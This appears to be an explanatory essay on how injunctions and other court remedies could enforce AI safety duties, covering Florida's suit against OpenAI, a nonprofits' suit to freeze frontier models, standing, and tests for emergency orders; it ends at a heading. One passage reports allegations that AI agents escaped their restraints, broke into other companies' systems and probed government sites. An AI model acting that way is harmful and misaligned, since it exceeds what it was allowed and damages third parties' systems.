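# How court orders could enforce AI safety duties, and what limiting them would cost

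## What a court remedy is and how it reaches an AI company

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He was asking for a remedy, which is what a court gives the winning side in a lawsuit. A remedy can be money, an injunction (an order to do something or not to do it), or both. Injunctions make up most of what lawyers call equitable relief, meaning remedies other than ordinary damages. A judge has discretion to grant or refuse equitable relief.

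Damages compensate for harm that has already happened. An injured person sues, proves that the defendant caused the injury, and collects money. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful, but the court does nothing until a loss has occurred. A court can, however, issue an injunction before any harm happens. A judge who does so is acting on a prediction, usually with less evidence than a trial would produce, and courts have traditionally reserved injunctions for injuries that money cannot repair.

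In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI, seeking damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the state's consumer law, and permanent court orders. The complaint seeks the orders on the ground that the public faces an injury "for which there is no adequate remedy at law", the legal phrase for harm that money cannot repair. A refund can repair an overcharged subscription, but money cannot repair a death or the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), since the stolen copies could not be recovered.

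### The kinds of order

Injunctions come in three kinds. A temporary restraining order is an emergency order that lasts days or weeks, and a judge can sometimes issue it before hearing the other side. A San Francisco judge used one in April 2026 to make OpenAI keep a ChatGPT account locked after its owner had allegedly used the chatbot to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge issues a preliminary injunction after hearing both sides, and it lasts until the court decides the case. In March 2026 a federal judge issued one that barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from sending its shopping agents into the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. A permanent injunction comes after the plaintiff has won and generally lasts until a court changes it. Apple has been under one since Epic Games,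 a game maker, won part of its 2021 case, and must let app developers point customers to other ways to pay.

State courts have their own names for remedies, and Florida calls its preliminary injunction a "temporary injunction." Walker and Lotz (2026) corrected their story, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, after first calling the request an emergency injunction.

In a consent order, the parties, such as an agency and a company, agree on terms and a judge signs them. The order is then as enforceable as any other. In April 2020, a federal judge in Washington approved one in which Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new oversight of its privacy practices.

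Anyone who disobeys an order risks contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge imposes sanctions to compensate the victim or compel obedience, such as a fine that grows each day until the company complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the accused has the protections of a criminal case. A single ruling can involve both. In April 2025 a federal judge in California held Apple in civil contempt for evading the order in the Epic case and referred the company to prosecutors for a possible criminal charge.

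Two more devices protect the party subject to a court order. A security bond is money, or a guarantee, that the party asking for an early order posts to pay the other side if the order proves wrong. A rival that wants an AI product off the market during a lawsuit might have to post enough to cover the lost sales. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 214. Injunctions* describes the federal bond rule as mandatory for everyone except the United States itself. But in practice judges often ask for no bond, or a nominal one, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 1 Limitation on Enforcement of Contempt Orders* (2025) notes. A stay suspends another order or a proceeding, often during an appeal. Perplexity got one on 16 March 2026, the day before the Amazon order would have taken effect, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported.

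### The life of an order

A judge can act on a danger only after someone files a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff sets out the facts, the legal claims and the remedies they want. The woman in the San Francisco case, who goes by Jane Doe in court, filed her complaint on 9 April 2026.

An emergency motion can follow within hours. Doe's lawyers gave notice that they would ask for a restraining order on the morning of 13 April. The *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026) asked the judge to cut the man off from every OpenAI product and to make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. It also asked for an "order to show cause", which would require OpenAI to explain why the court should not issue a preliminary injunction next.

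Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI that same day to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, and to hand the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, so the order to keep it locked only stopped the company from restoring it before the hearing. That mattered if Doe's complaint is right that, in August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down, and a human reviewer restored it the next day.

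Federal courts follow Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. A federal judge may issue a restraining order without notice to the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before that side can respond. The applicant's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. The order expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for a like period for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer extension. The hearing on a preliminary injunction takes priority over nearly everything else on the judge's calendar, and the restrained company can ask the judge to end the order on two days' notice. State courts set their own time limits, and Doe's order was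 set to run for more than three weeks.

Courts deny many emergency motions. In March 2026 a Vermont judge denied one against OpenAI from a man who wanted to stop software updates because he claimed they would destroy four "autonomous presences" he was in contact with. The order, which the Vermont Judiciary published, describes an injunction as an extraordinary remedy, "not routinely granted unless the right to relief is clear".

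If the case goes on, the judge hears both sides and rules on the preliminary injunction. Rule 65 requires the order to give reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail without referring to another document. A bare command to build no new models without guardrails would have trouble meeting these requirements, because it doesn't define a guardrail or say whether a fine-tuned version of an old model counts as new. The order binds the company, its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knows of it and acts in concert with them. A contractor that knowingly helped an AI lab get around an order could therefore also face contempt.

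The trial comes next, and if the plaintiff wins, the judge may issue a permanent injunction. The judge can also combine the preliminary injunction hearing with the trial and decide everything at once.

The side that wins a court order has to notice any disobedience, prove it, and file a motion to enforce the order. One example involving AI is a California case that an employer, Capconvert, brought against a former employee and his new company. The judge had issued a restraining order that barred them from using Capconvert's information or AI tools built with it. On 28 July 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that they had violated the order by continuing to operate AI agents that they had developed with that information or that still had access to it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). To comply, they would have had to switch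 off the agents or their access to the information.

After a finding like that, a court can punish contempt with fines or jail. The U.S. Marshals Service, part of the Justice Department, carries out federal courts' sanctions. If the order required a specific act, a federal judge can also appoint someone else to do it at the disobedient party's expense.

A company under a preliminary injunction in federal court can appeal at once, but it has to obey in the meantime unless it gets a stay, which suspends the order. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) recounts. The order restricted Perplexity's access and also required it to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained and certify that it had complied. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity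 Over Comet Browser Access*, Judge Maxine Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to seek a stay from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court granted the stay and, on 4 August, threw out the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind from a federal appeals court. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" its computers, because in their view the user does so with the tool's help, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains.

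### Where the duty comes from

The Perplexity appeal depended on whether the company had broken a law, and every injunction ultimately depends on a legal violation. A judge cannot order a company to test a model just because testing would be wise. For a court, an AI safety duty is a legal obligation on a developer or deployer meant to prevent serious harm, for instance by testing a model, reporting incidents or withholding a release. It can come from an AI statute, a general law or the company's own promise.

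In 2025, California passed an AI-specific statute that requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. A judge can apply a duty like this fairly easily, at least for reporting, because the legislature has already described the conduct and the judge only has to determine whether the report arrived.

General law covers more ground than an AI statute but leaves more to argue about. Florida's consumer protection act forbids unfair and deceptive trade practices without mentioning any technology, so the state could sue over a chatbot without waiting for an AI statute. In its complaint, Florida alleges that it was unfair for OpenAI to offer ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing", among other things, and adds claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida does not claim to be enforcing the federal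 children's privacy statute, but argues that breaking it is an unfair practice under the state's own act. The word "adequate" is a weak point in the case because no statute sets a standard for testing chatbots, so the judge would have to settle on one.

A company's promise binds it directly if it is part of a contract, but public safety pledges mostly are not. A plaintiff can instead use consumer law to argue that a company deceives its customers when it advertises a safeguard it lacks. Florida makes this argument about OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and its assurances about safety testing. However, a court order against deception most naturally forbids the false statement, so a company can often comply by dropping the claim without changing the product. Promises about the future are even harder to enforce this way, because a company that openly revises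 its policy may not be deceiving anyone.

### Who is under the order

Doe, Amazon and Florida all went to court to restrain an AI company, but sometimes an AI company seeks the order. Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. Judge Donovan Frank refused a restraining order mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing and filed three days before it took effect, Techdirt reported. An order in xAI's favor would have restrained the state and suspended a duty on AI companies.

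Courts also issue orders against governments, and these get most of the political attention. In February 2025, medical colleges got a federal court in Massachusetts to temporarily block a change in how the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, pays for research overhead. By April the block was permanent and nationwide, and an appeals court upheld it in 2026. The case appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026), which counts 50 such orders in the second Trump administration, excluding orders that bind states or private parties.

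A universal injunction stops a government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts may issue orders only as broad as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An order making OpenAI change ChatGPT for every user worldwide would not be a universal injunction in this sense, because it would bind a company rather than a government. But the complete-relief rule may still limit how broad an order a federal court can issue when a single user sues.

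Some proposals on bonds and contempt grew out of a dispute over orders against the executive branch but would apply more widely. Senator Grassley was concerned with those orders when he urged the attorney general in a letter to press for bonds, writing that they "can cost the American taxpayers billions of dollars". The bond rule he invoked applies whoever the defendant is. A provision that the House passed in May 2025, and that never became law, would have stopped federal courts from enforcing contempt of an injunction where "no security was given". As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, its text was not limited to orders against the government, so it would apparently have covered private companies and states as well. A judge could then have punished Perplexity for ignoring the Amazon order only if Amazon had posted a bond. The provision would not have affected Doe's order or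 any order Florida wins in its own courts, because it did not apply to state courts.

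## Who can ask a court to restrain an AI developer

Anyone who asks a judge to restrain an AI developer needs both standing (an injury of their own that the court can repair) and a law that allows the order. Jane Doe, the alleged victim of harassment, had an obvious injury. Amazon had one too, but its legal claim was too weak to keep its injunction.

A person who fears that the next model will help someone build a biological weapon is in a worse position to ask a court for an order, because they have not yet been harmed and everyone else faces the same danger.

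### Standing in federal court

The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling for the plaintiff is likely to remedy it.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this test to 8,185 people whom TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and those people could collect damages. The Court held that the other 6,332 could not sue in federal court. TransUnion had mishandled their files too, but it had not sent the false flags to any business, and five of the nine justices ruled that a violation without concrete harm is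 not enough. The majority added that a risk of future harm alone cannot support damages but can support an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

Plaintiffs have some room to sue over AI dangers, but probably not much. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because it depended on a series of guesses about what officials and judges would do. A suit over a model that nobody has trained yet has a similar weakness, because the company would have to build the model, its safeguards would have to fail, and the resulting harm would have to reach the plaintiff.

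A past injury may not be enough to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man unconscious during a traffic stop. He could seek damages, but not an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. Parents whose child died after talking to a chatbot could face the same problem in federal court if they asked a judge to order changes to the chatbot.

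Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court for a temporary restraining order that would have kept OpenAI from deploying its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate safety measures. The obvious objection is that any other Hawaii resident could have made the same complaint.

### State courts and attorneys general

State courts do not have to follow these rules, because the constitutional limit binds only federal courts, but Texas courts apply much the same test. Florida's Supreme Court has held that plaintiffs need standing, though not in the rigid federal form. In California, the legislature largely decides who may sue under a statute.

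A state attorney general usually need not show a personal injury, because the office sues on the public's behalf under laws that authorize it to do so. Florida's consumer protection act lets the state seek an order against anyone who has violated the act or is likely to. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the state needed only a short paragraph on its authority to sue, stating that it had investigated and had determined that the case served the public interest. The state also says it has wide discretion to bring common-law claims, which are based on past court decisions rather than statutes. Florida still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law, and to collect damages it has to prove losses.

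Standing also affects which court hears a case. A company can often move a state lawsuit to federal court if it raises a federal question. But if the judge then finds that the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the judge has to send the case back. So a developer can't count on using the stricter federal rule to end a case that began in state court.

### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, Florida. Four of the ten claims are under the consumer protection act, and one concerns personal data collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six include gross negligence, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation.

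Florida alleges that ChatGPT has given advice on murder, encouraged suicide and made minors addicted to it. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, partly because he allegedly pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that it raised a federal question because the complaint refers to the federal children's privacy statute (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida had anticipated this and expressly disclaimed any federal claim in the complaint. A state attorney general can enforce the privacy statute directly, but only in federal court.

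On 10 July, Florida asked Cannon to return the case to state court and make OpenAI pay the state's costs. The state called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of stalling, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September, reports that the court sent the case back because it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on a breach of federal law. The court also found that the federal statute did not displace state law so completely that the claims became federal.

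On 28 September, Uthmeier filed his motion for a temporary injunction in Highlands County. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he wants new models to have guardrails from a third party. Stan lists his other requests. OpenAI would have to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, reliability and accuracy. Uthmeier also wants the judge to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

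In its June lawsuit, Florida asked for a permanent ban on carrying out the unlawful practices it listed "in the State of Florida", on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and on collecting young children's data without safeguards. It did not specifically ask for a halt to new models. An early order normally can't give a plaintiff more than it could get by winning, so OpenAI may argue that Florida's motion goes further than its lawsuit. Florida's best answer is that its list of unlawful practices includes designing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing.

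To justify the halt, Uthmeier cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents got past their restraints. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked RubyGems, a service for programmers. They also tried to hack US government websites and gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That count includes agents creating message boards and prompting themselves, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Walker and Lotz note that most incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The break-ins are more serious, but none of the targets Uthmeier named is a Florida consumer.

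The motion also uses the industry's own statements. Altman and other AI leaders had publicly supported slowing down, and Florida's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

These statements may help Florida show that the danger is real and that a slower pace is feasible. They do not amount to consent, because a company can favor a rule for the whole industry and still oppose an order that stops it while its rivals continue. In response to the motion, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company would work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

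OpenAI had also recently paused training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, and it could argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Judges are generally wary of that argument, since a company that stops voluntarily can start again.

OpenAI's arguments in other cases suggest how it might fight this one. In October, it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. If the Highlands County judge agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida would lose its defective design and failure-to-warn claims, but not its consumer protection ones. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, a defense that a victim's widow contested,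 according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defense seems strongest against the order Florida wants on how ChatGPT talks.

The court had not ruled on the motion as of 18 November. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a technology policy database, listed the case as "under deliberation" on that date, with the September motion as its latest event.

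### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXSI, from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey, but he represents private groups here and cannot rely on a state's authority.

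The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A private plaintiff can use it to get an injunction or recover money the defendant took, but not damages. The law also covers practices that a company has only proposed, which helps in a case about future models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

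No California statute bans either of these outright. But the word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs base a claim on violations of other laws, and the groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. These allegations closely resemble California's definition of a nuisance, which covers anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. The companies could respond that the groups are trying to avoid a limit in nuisance law, which normally lets a private party sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered some special injury.

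The groups also have to show that the companies cost them money or property, a condition that California voters added to the Unfair Competition Law in 2004. They claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms each company's models threaten. This argument would probably fail in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something.

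California's rule on who can sue is more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had used staff time to respond to an insurer's policy that threatened the association's mission. The mission must predate the dispute, and work on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The nonprofits will probably have to show what work they gave up and connect it to each of the five companies.

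The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment. By 13 November none had filed a response in court, and no judge had ruled.

### Can these laws support a halt to development?

Florida's consumer protection act applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing a good or service. Offering ChatGPT to teenagers easily fits that definition, but training an unreleased model is harder to fit within it. The state would also have to show that unfair conduct causes consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid.

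Florida could argue that development and sale are not really separate, because OpenAI by default uses customers' conversations to improve ChatGPT. But that argument supports an order about customers' data better than a halt to all new models.

A nuisance claim doesn't depend on the victim being the developer's customer. If an agent in testing breaks into a hospital's computers, the harm could affect the public even if the hospital never bought anything from the developer. In its complaint, Florida defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". That is broad enough to cover almost anything, which is why many lawyers distrust such claims. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes influential summaries of the law, considers public nuisance the wrong tool for harms from products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw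 out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

A Florida case, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), is an even more direct problem for Uthmeier. Miami-Dade County wanted a judge to make gun companies redesign their weapons. An appeals court refused, reasoning that the county was asking judges to regulate an industry, which was the legislature's job. Trial judges elsewhere in Florida generally must follow such a decision unless another of the state's appeals courts has disagreed. Uthmeier can point out that he represents the state, not a county, and that Florida's legislature had reserved gun regulation for itself.

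Leslie Kendrick, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has argued that broad nuisance suits can be a reasonable second-best response when regulation has failed. California's courts have been more receptive to such suits than Oklahoma's. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. The ruling helps the nonprofits, but it required the paint makers to pay for cleaning up an existing hazard, not to stop developing future products.

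A California judge could also decline to hear the nonprofits' claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require the court to do a regulator's job or set complex economic policy. The developers will probably also argue that the legislature considered advanced AI in 2025 and chose to require safety frameworks and incident reports rather than impose a ban. That argument wouldn't automatically defeat the claim, because California's Supreme Court has held that another statute blocks an unfair-competition suit only if it bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. A duty to publish a safety framework does not clearly permit a company to build any AI system it chooses.

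An order narrower than a complete halt would be easier to defend under either state's law. A judge could, for instance, forbid OpenAI from calling an untested model safe, or require it to fix a security flaw that has already let agents into other people's computers. A complete halt would require proof that no lesser order would work, and the companies could propose many alternatives.

### Can one state's judge govern work done in another?

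OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so Uthmeier is asking a Florida judge to control work that happens mostly elsewhere. The judge probably has jurisdiction over the company. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and in *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a company that cultivates a market in a state can face related lawsuits there. Jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California, is less certain. Florida bases its claim on his personal role in decisions that affected Floridians.

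Courts have long held that a judge with power over a defendant can order that defendant to act, or stop acting, somewhere else. It is less clear whether Florida's law can reach that far. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company to change conduct that is lawful in other states. OpenAI could argue that Florida is trying to do this by seeking control over model training in states that have not forbidden it. Florida could answer that an AI agent inside a California lab can harm a Floridian over the internet.

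Florida would have a stronger case for an order about which models OpenAI can offer to Floridians. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. By the same reasoning, Florida could probably require independent testing before a model goes on sale there. But that wouldn't address incidents during development, which are the ones Uthmeier cites as grounds for a halt.

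Distance matters less in the San Francisco case because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in or near the city. A judge there could forbid their executives from starting a training run even if the computers were in Texas. But the defendants can argue that stopping them would leave developers in China and elsewhere free to create the same danger. The nonprofits answer that each defendant's models already threaten serious harm on their own.

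## How a judge decides whether to issue an emergency order

Even a plaintiff with a clear right to sue can wait years for a decision. Elon Musk filed his federal suit against OpenAI in August 2024, and a jury decided it in May 2026. An AI company can build and release several models in that time. Judges can issue emergency orders in the meantime, though they will get some of these early decisions wrong.

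### The four-part test

The Supreme Court said in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. Federal judges generally use the same test for temporary restraining orders.

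Environmental groups had brought the case to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California, because the sound can injure whales. The lower courts thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough when the plaintiffs had a strong legal claim. The Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. It lifted the limits the Navy had challenged because it thought the need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to the whales and the people who study them.

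The word "likely" is a serious obstacle for anyone who sues over a possible AI catastrophe. A plaintiff who claims that a model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster concedes that disaster is unlikely. The plaintiff could argue that exposure to the risk is itself the harm, but *Winter* makes that argument harder to win. In 1989, before *Winter*, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, accepted a version of it in an environmental case, reasoning that officials who decide without studying the consequences create an added risk.

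Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can make up for weakness on one part of the test with strength on another. The Ninth Circuit allows this under a "sliding scale," which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an order if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor, irreparable harm is likely, and the order is in the public interest. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland and Virginia, requires a clear showing on each part.

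Judges are also more willing to preserve a situation than to change it. That principle was easy to apply to a ChatGPT account that OpenAI had already suspended. It is harder to apply to a lab in the middle of a training run, because the lab can argue that the existing situation is ongoing training, while the plaintiff can argue that it is a world without the new model.

### When a government asks

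In 2022 Starbucks fired seven workers who were trying to unionize a store in Memphis. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, asked a court to make Starbucks rehire them while the agency handled their case. The lower courts used an easier test than the one in *Winter*. The agency had to show only that the order would be "just and proper" and that there was "reasonable cause" to believe Starbucks had broken the law.

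In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that approach. The labor statute let judges grant temporary relief they considered "just and proper", and the Court did not think those words were clear enough to replace the traditional test. The Court objected that under the easier test the agency could succeed with any legal theory that was not frivolous. If Congress creates an AI regulator and wants it to get emergency orders more easily than a private plaintiff can, it will have to say so clearly in the statute.

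Congress has relaxed the usual test for a preliminary injunction before. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a judge who considers the commission's request for one weighs the equities and the commission's likelihood of success. Courts have read this to mean that the commission need not prove irreparable harm.

Some state courts also make it easier for governments to get injunctions. Florida courts presume irreparable harm when a government seeks an injunction to protect public health or safety under its general regulatory powers, which may help Uthmeier with his motion against OpenAI. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court adopted a weaker presumption. If a government will probably prove a violation of a law that specifically provides for injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome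 this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then has to weigh the actual harms on both sides. A developer facing a halt to an expensive training run could probably show this.

### Posner's formula

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, suggested a way to weigh those harms in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which wanted an order to keep the contract going until trial. Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if:

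P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side of the formula is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Posner upheld the distributor's injunction. He said he did not mean to force judges to put numbers on everything, and his court later clarified that the formula summarizes the traditional factors and does not replace them.

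Suppose a plaintiff wants to delay the release of a new AI model. The judge thinks the plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning at trial, and the delay would cost the developer $5 billion that it could never recover. The right side of the formula is 0.8 × $5 billion, or $4 billion. The left side is 0.2 × Hp, so the harm to the plaintiff must exceed $20 billion for the formula to favor a delay.

Now suppose the feared harm is an accident that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the judge should refuse the order. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the judge should grant it. The decision changes at 2%, where the expected loss is $20 billion.

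The stronger the legal claim, the smaller the risk that can justify an order:

| Chance that the plaintiff wins at trial | Expected harm needed to justify the order | Chance of a $1 trillion loss that produces that harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than $45 billion | more than 4.5% |
| 20% | more than $20 billion | more than 2% |
| 50% | more than $5 billion | more than 0.5% |
| 80% | more than $1.25 billion | more than 0.125% |

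The first column is the chance that the plaintiff is right about the law and the facts. The last column is the chance of a disaster, counting only the risk that the order would remove before trial. If rival developers would create half the danger anyway, an order against one company removes only the other half, so a 3% risk counts as 1.5% and the plaintiff in the example loses.

Nobody can measure a probability like this well enough to tell 1% from 3%. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, for outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those estimates covered the long-run effects of AI in general, but a judge would need to know the risk from one company's model over the year or two before trial. The two sides would presumably hire experts who gave very different numbers.

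The formula can also conflict with *Winter*. In the example, a 3% chance of a $1 trillion loss is enough to justify the order. But a harm with a 3% chance of happening is not "likely", so a federal judge who followed *Winter* literally would refuse the order however large the loss.

### How courts handled earlier fears of catastrophe

Courts have heard several cases about new technologies that might cause widespread and irreversible harm. They have mostly avoided estimating how likely the harm was.

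In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), activists sued to stop University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. It would have been the first deliberate release of engineered organisms that the National Institutes of Health had approved. The plaintiffs feared that the bacteria would spread. A federal appeals court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, but it kept the experiment on hold because environmental law required the agency to consider the risk of spread and it had not done so properly. The court lifted the part of the injunction that had stopped the agency from approving any other releases. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after further review.

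The plaintiffs in that case had an advantage that most AI plaintiffs lack, because a federal statute required the agency to study the environmental effects before it acted. The judges only had to decide whether it had done so. Developers generally don't need federal approval to release an AI model, so plaintiffs usually have no government review to challenge.

Even with such a duty, an order can go too far. *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) concerned alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive weedkiller. Farmers feared that its pollen would contaminate their conventional alfalfa. A federal judge found that the Department of Agriculture had approved the crop without the required environmental study. The judge canceled the approval and banned almost all new planting nationwide until the department finished the study. The Supreme Court reversed the ban by seven votes to one. It held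 that judges may not treat an injunction as the normal response to a missing study. The department might have allowed limited planting with safeguards, and the farmers could have sued again if those safeguards were too weak. The ban was also unnecessary because canceling the approval had already made planting illegal.

An AI developer facing a total halt could cite *Monsanto* and offer to release its model to only a few customers or without its most dangerous abilities.

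In a 2011 case, a federal appeals court came closer to weighing the risk itself. Michigan and other states wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to close shipping locks near Chicago to keep Asian carp, an invasive fish, out of the Great Lakes. The court accepted that there was a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion, which would cause irreparable harm. It still refused the order, partly because government agencies were already working hard to keep the fish out. An AI company could make a similar argument about its own safety work, though a judge would have more reason to doubt the company than public agencies, because it profits from continuing.

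In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the Swiss-French border, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe. She ruled that the United States' contribution, less than a tenth of the construction cost, did not make the collider a "major federal action" that required an environmental study. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, also without deciding whether the collider was safe. It held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give a plaintiff standing, and that the American government did not control the collider.

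### When the possible loss is everything
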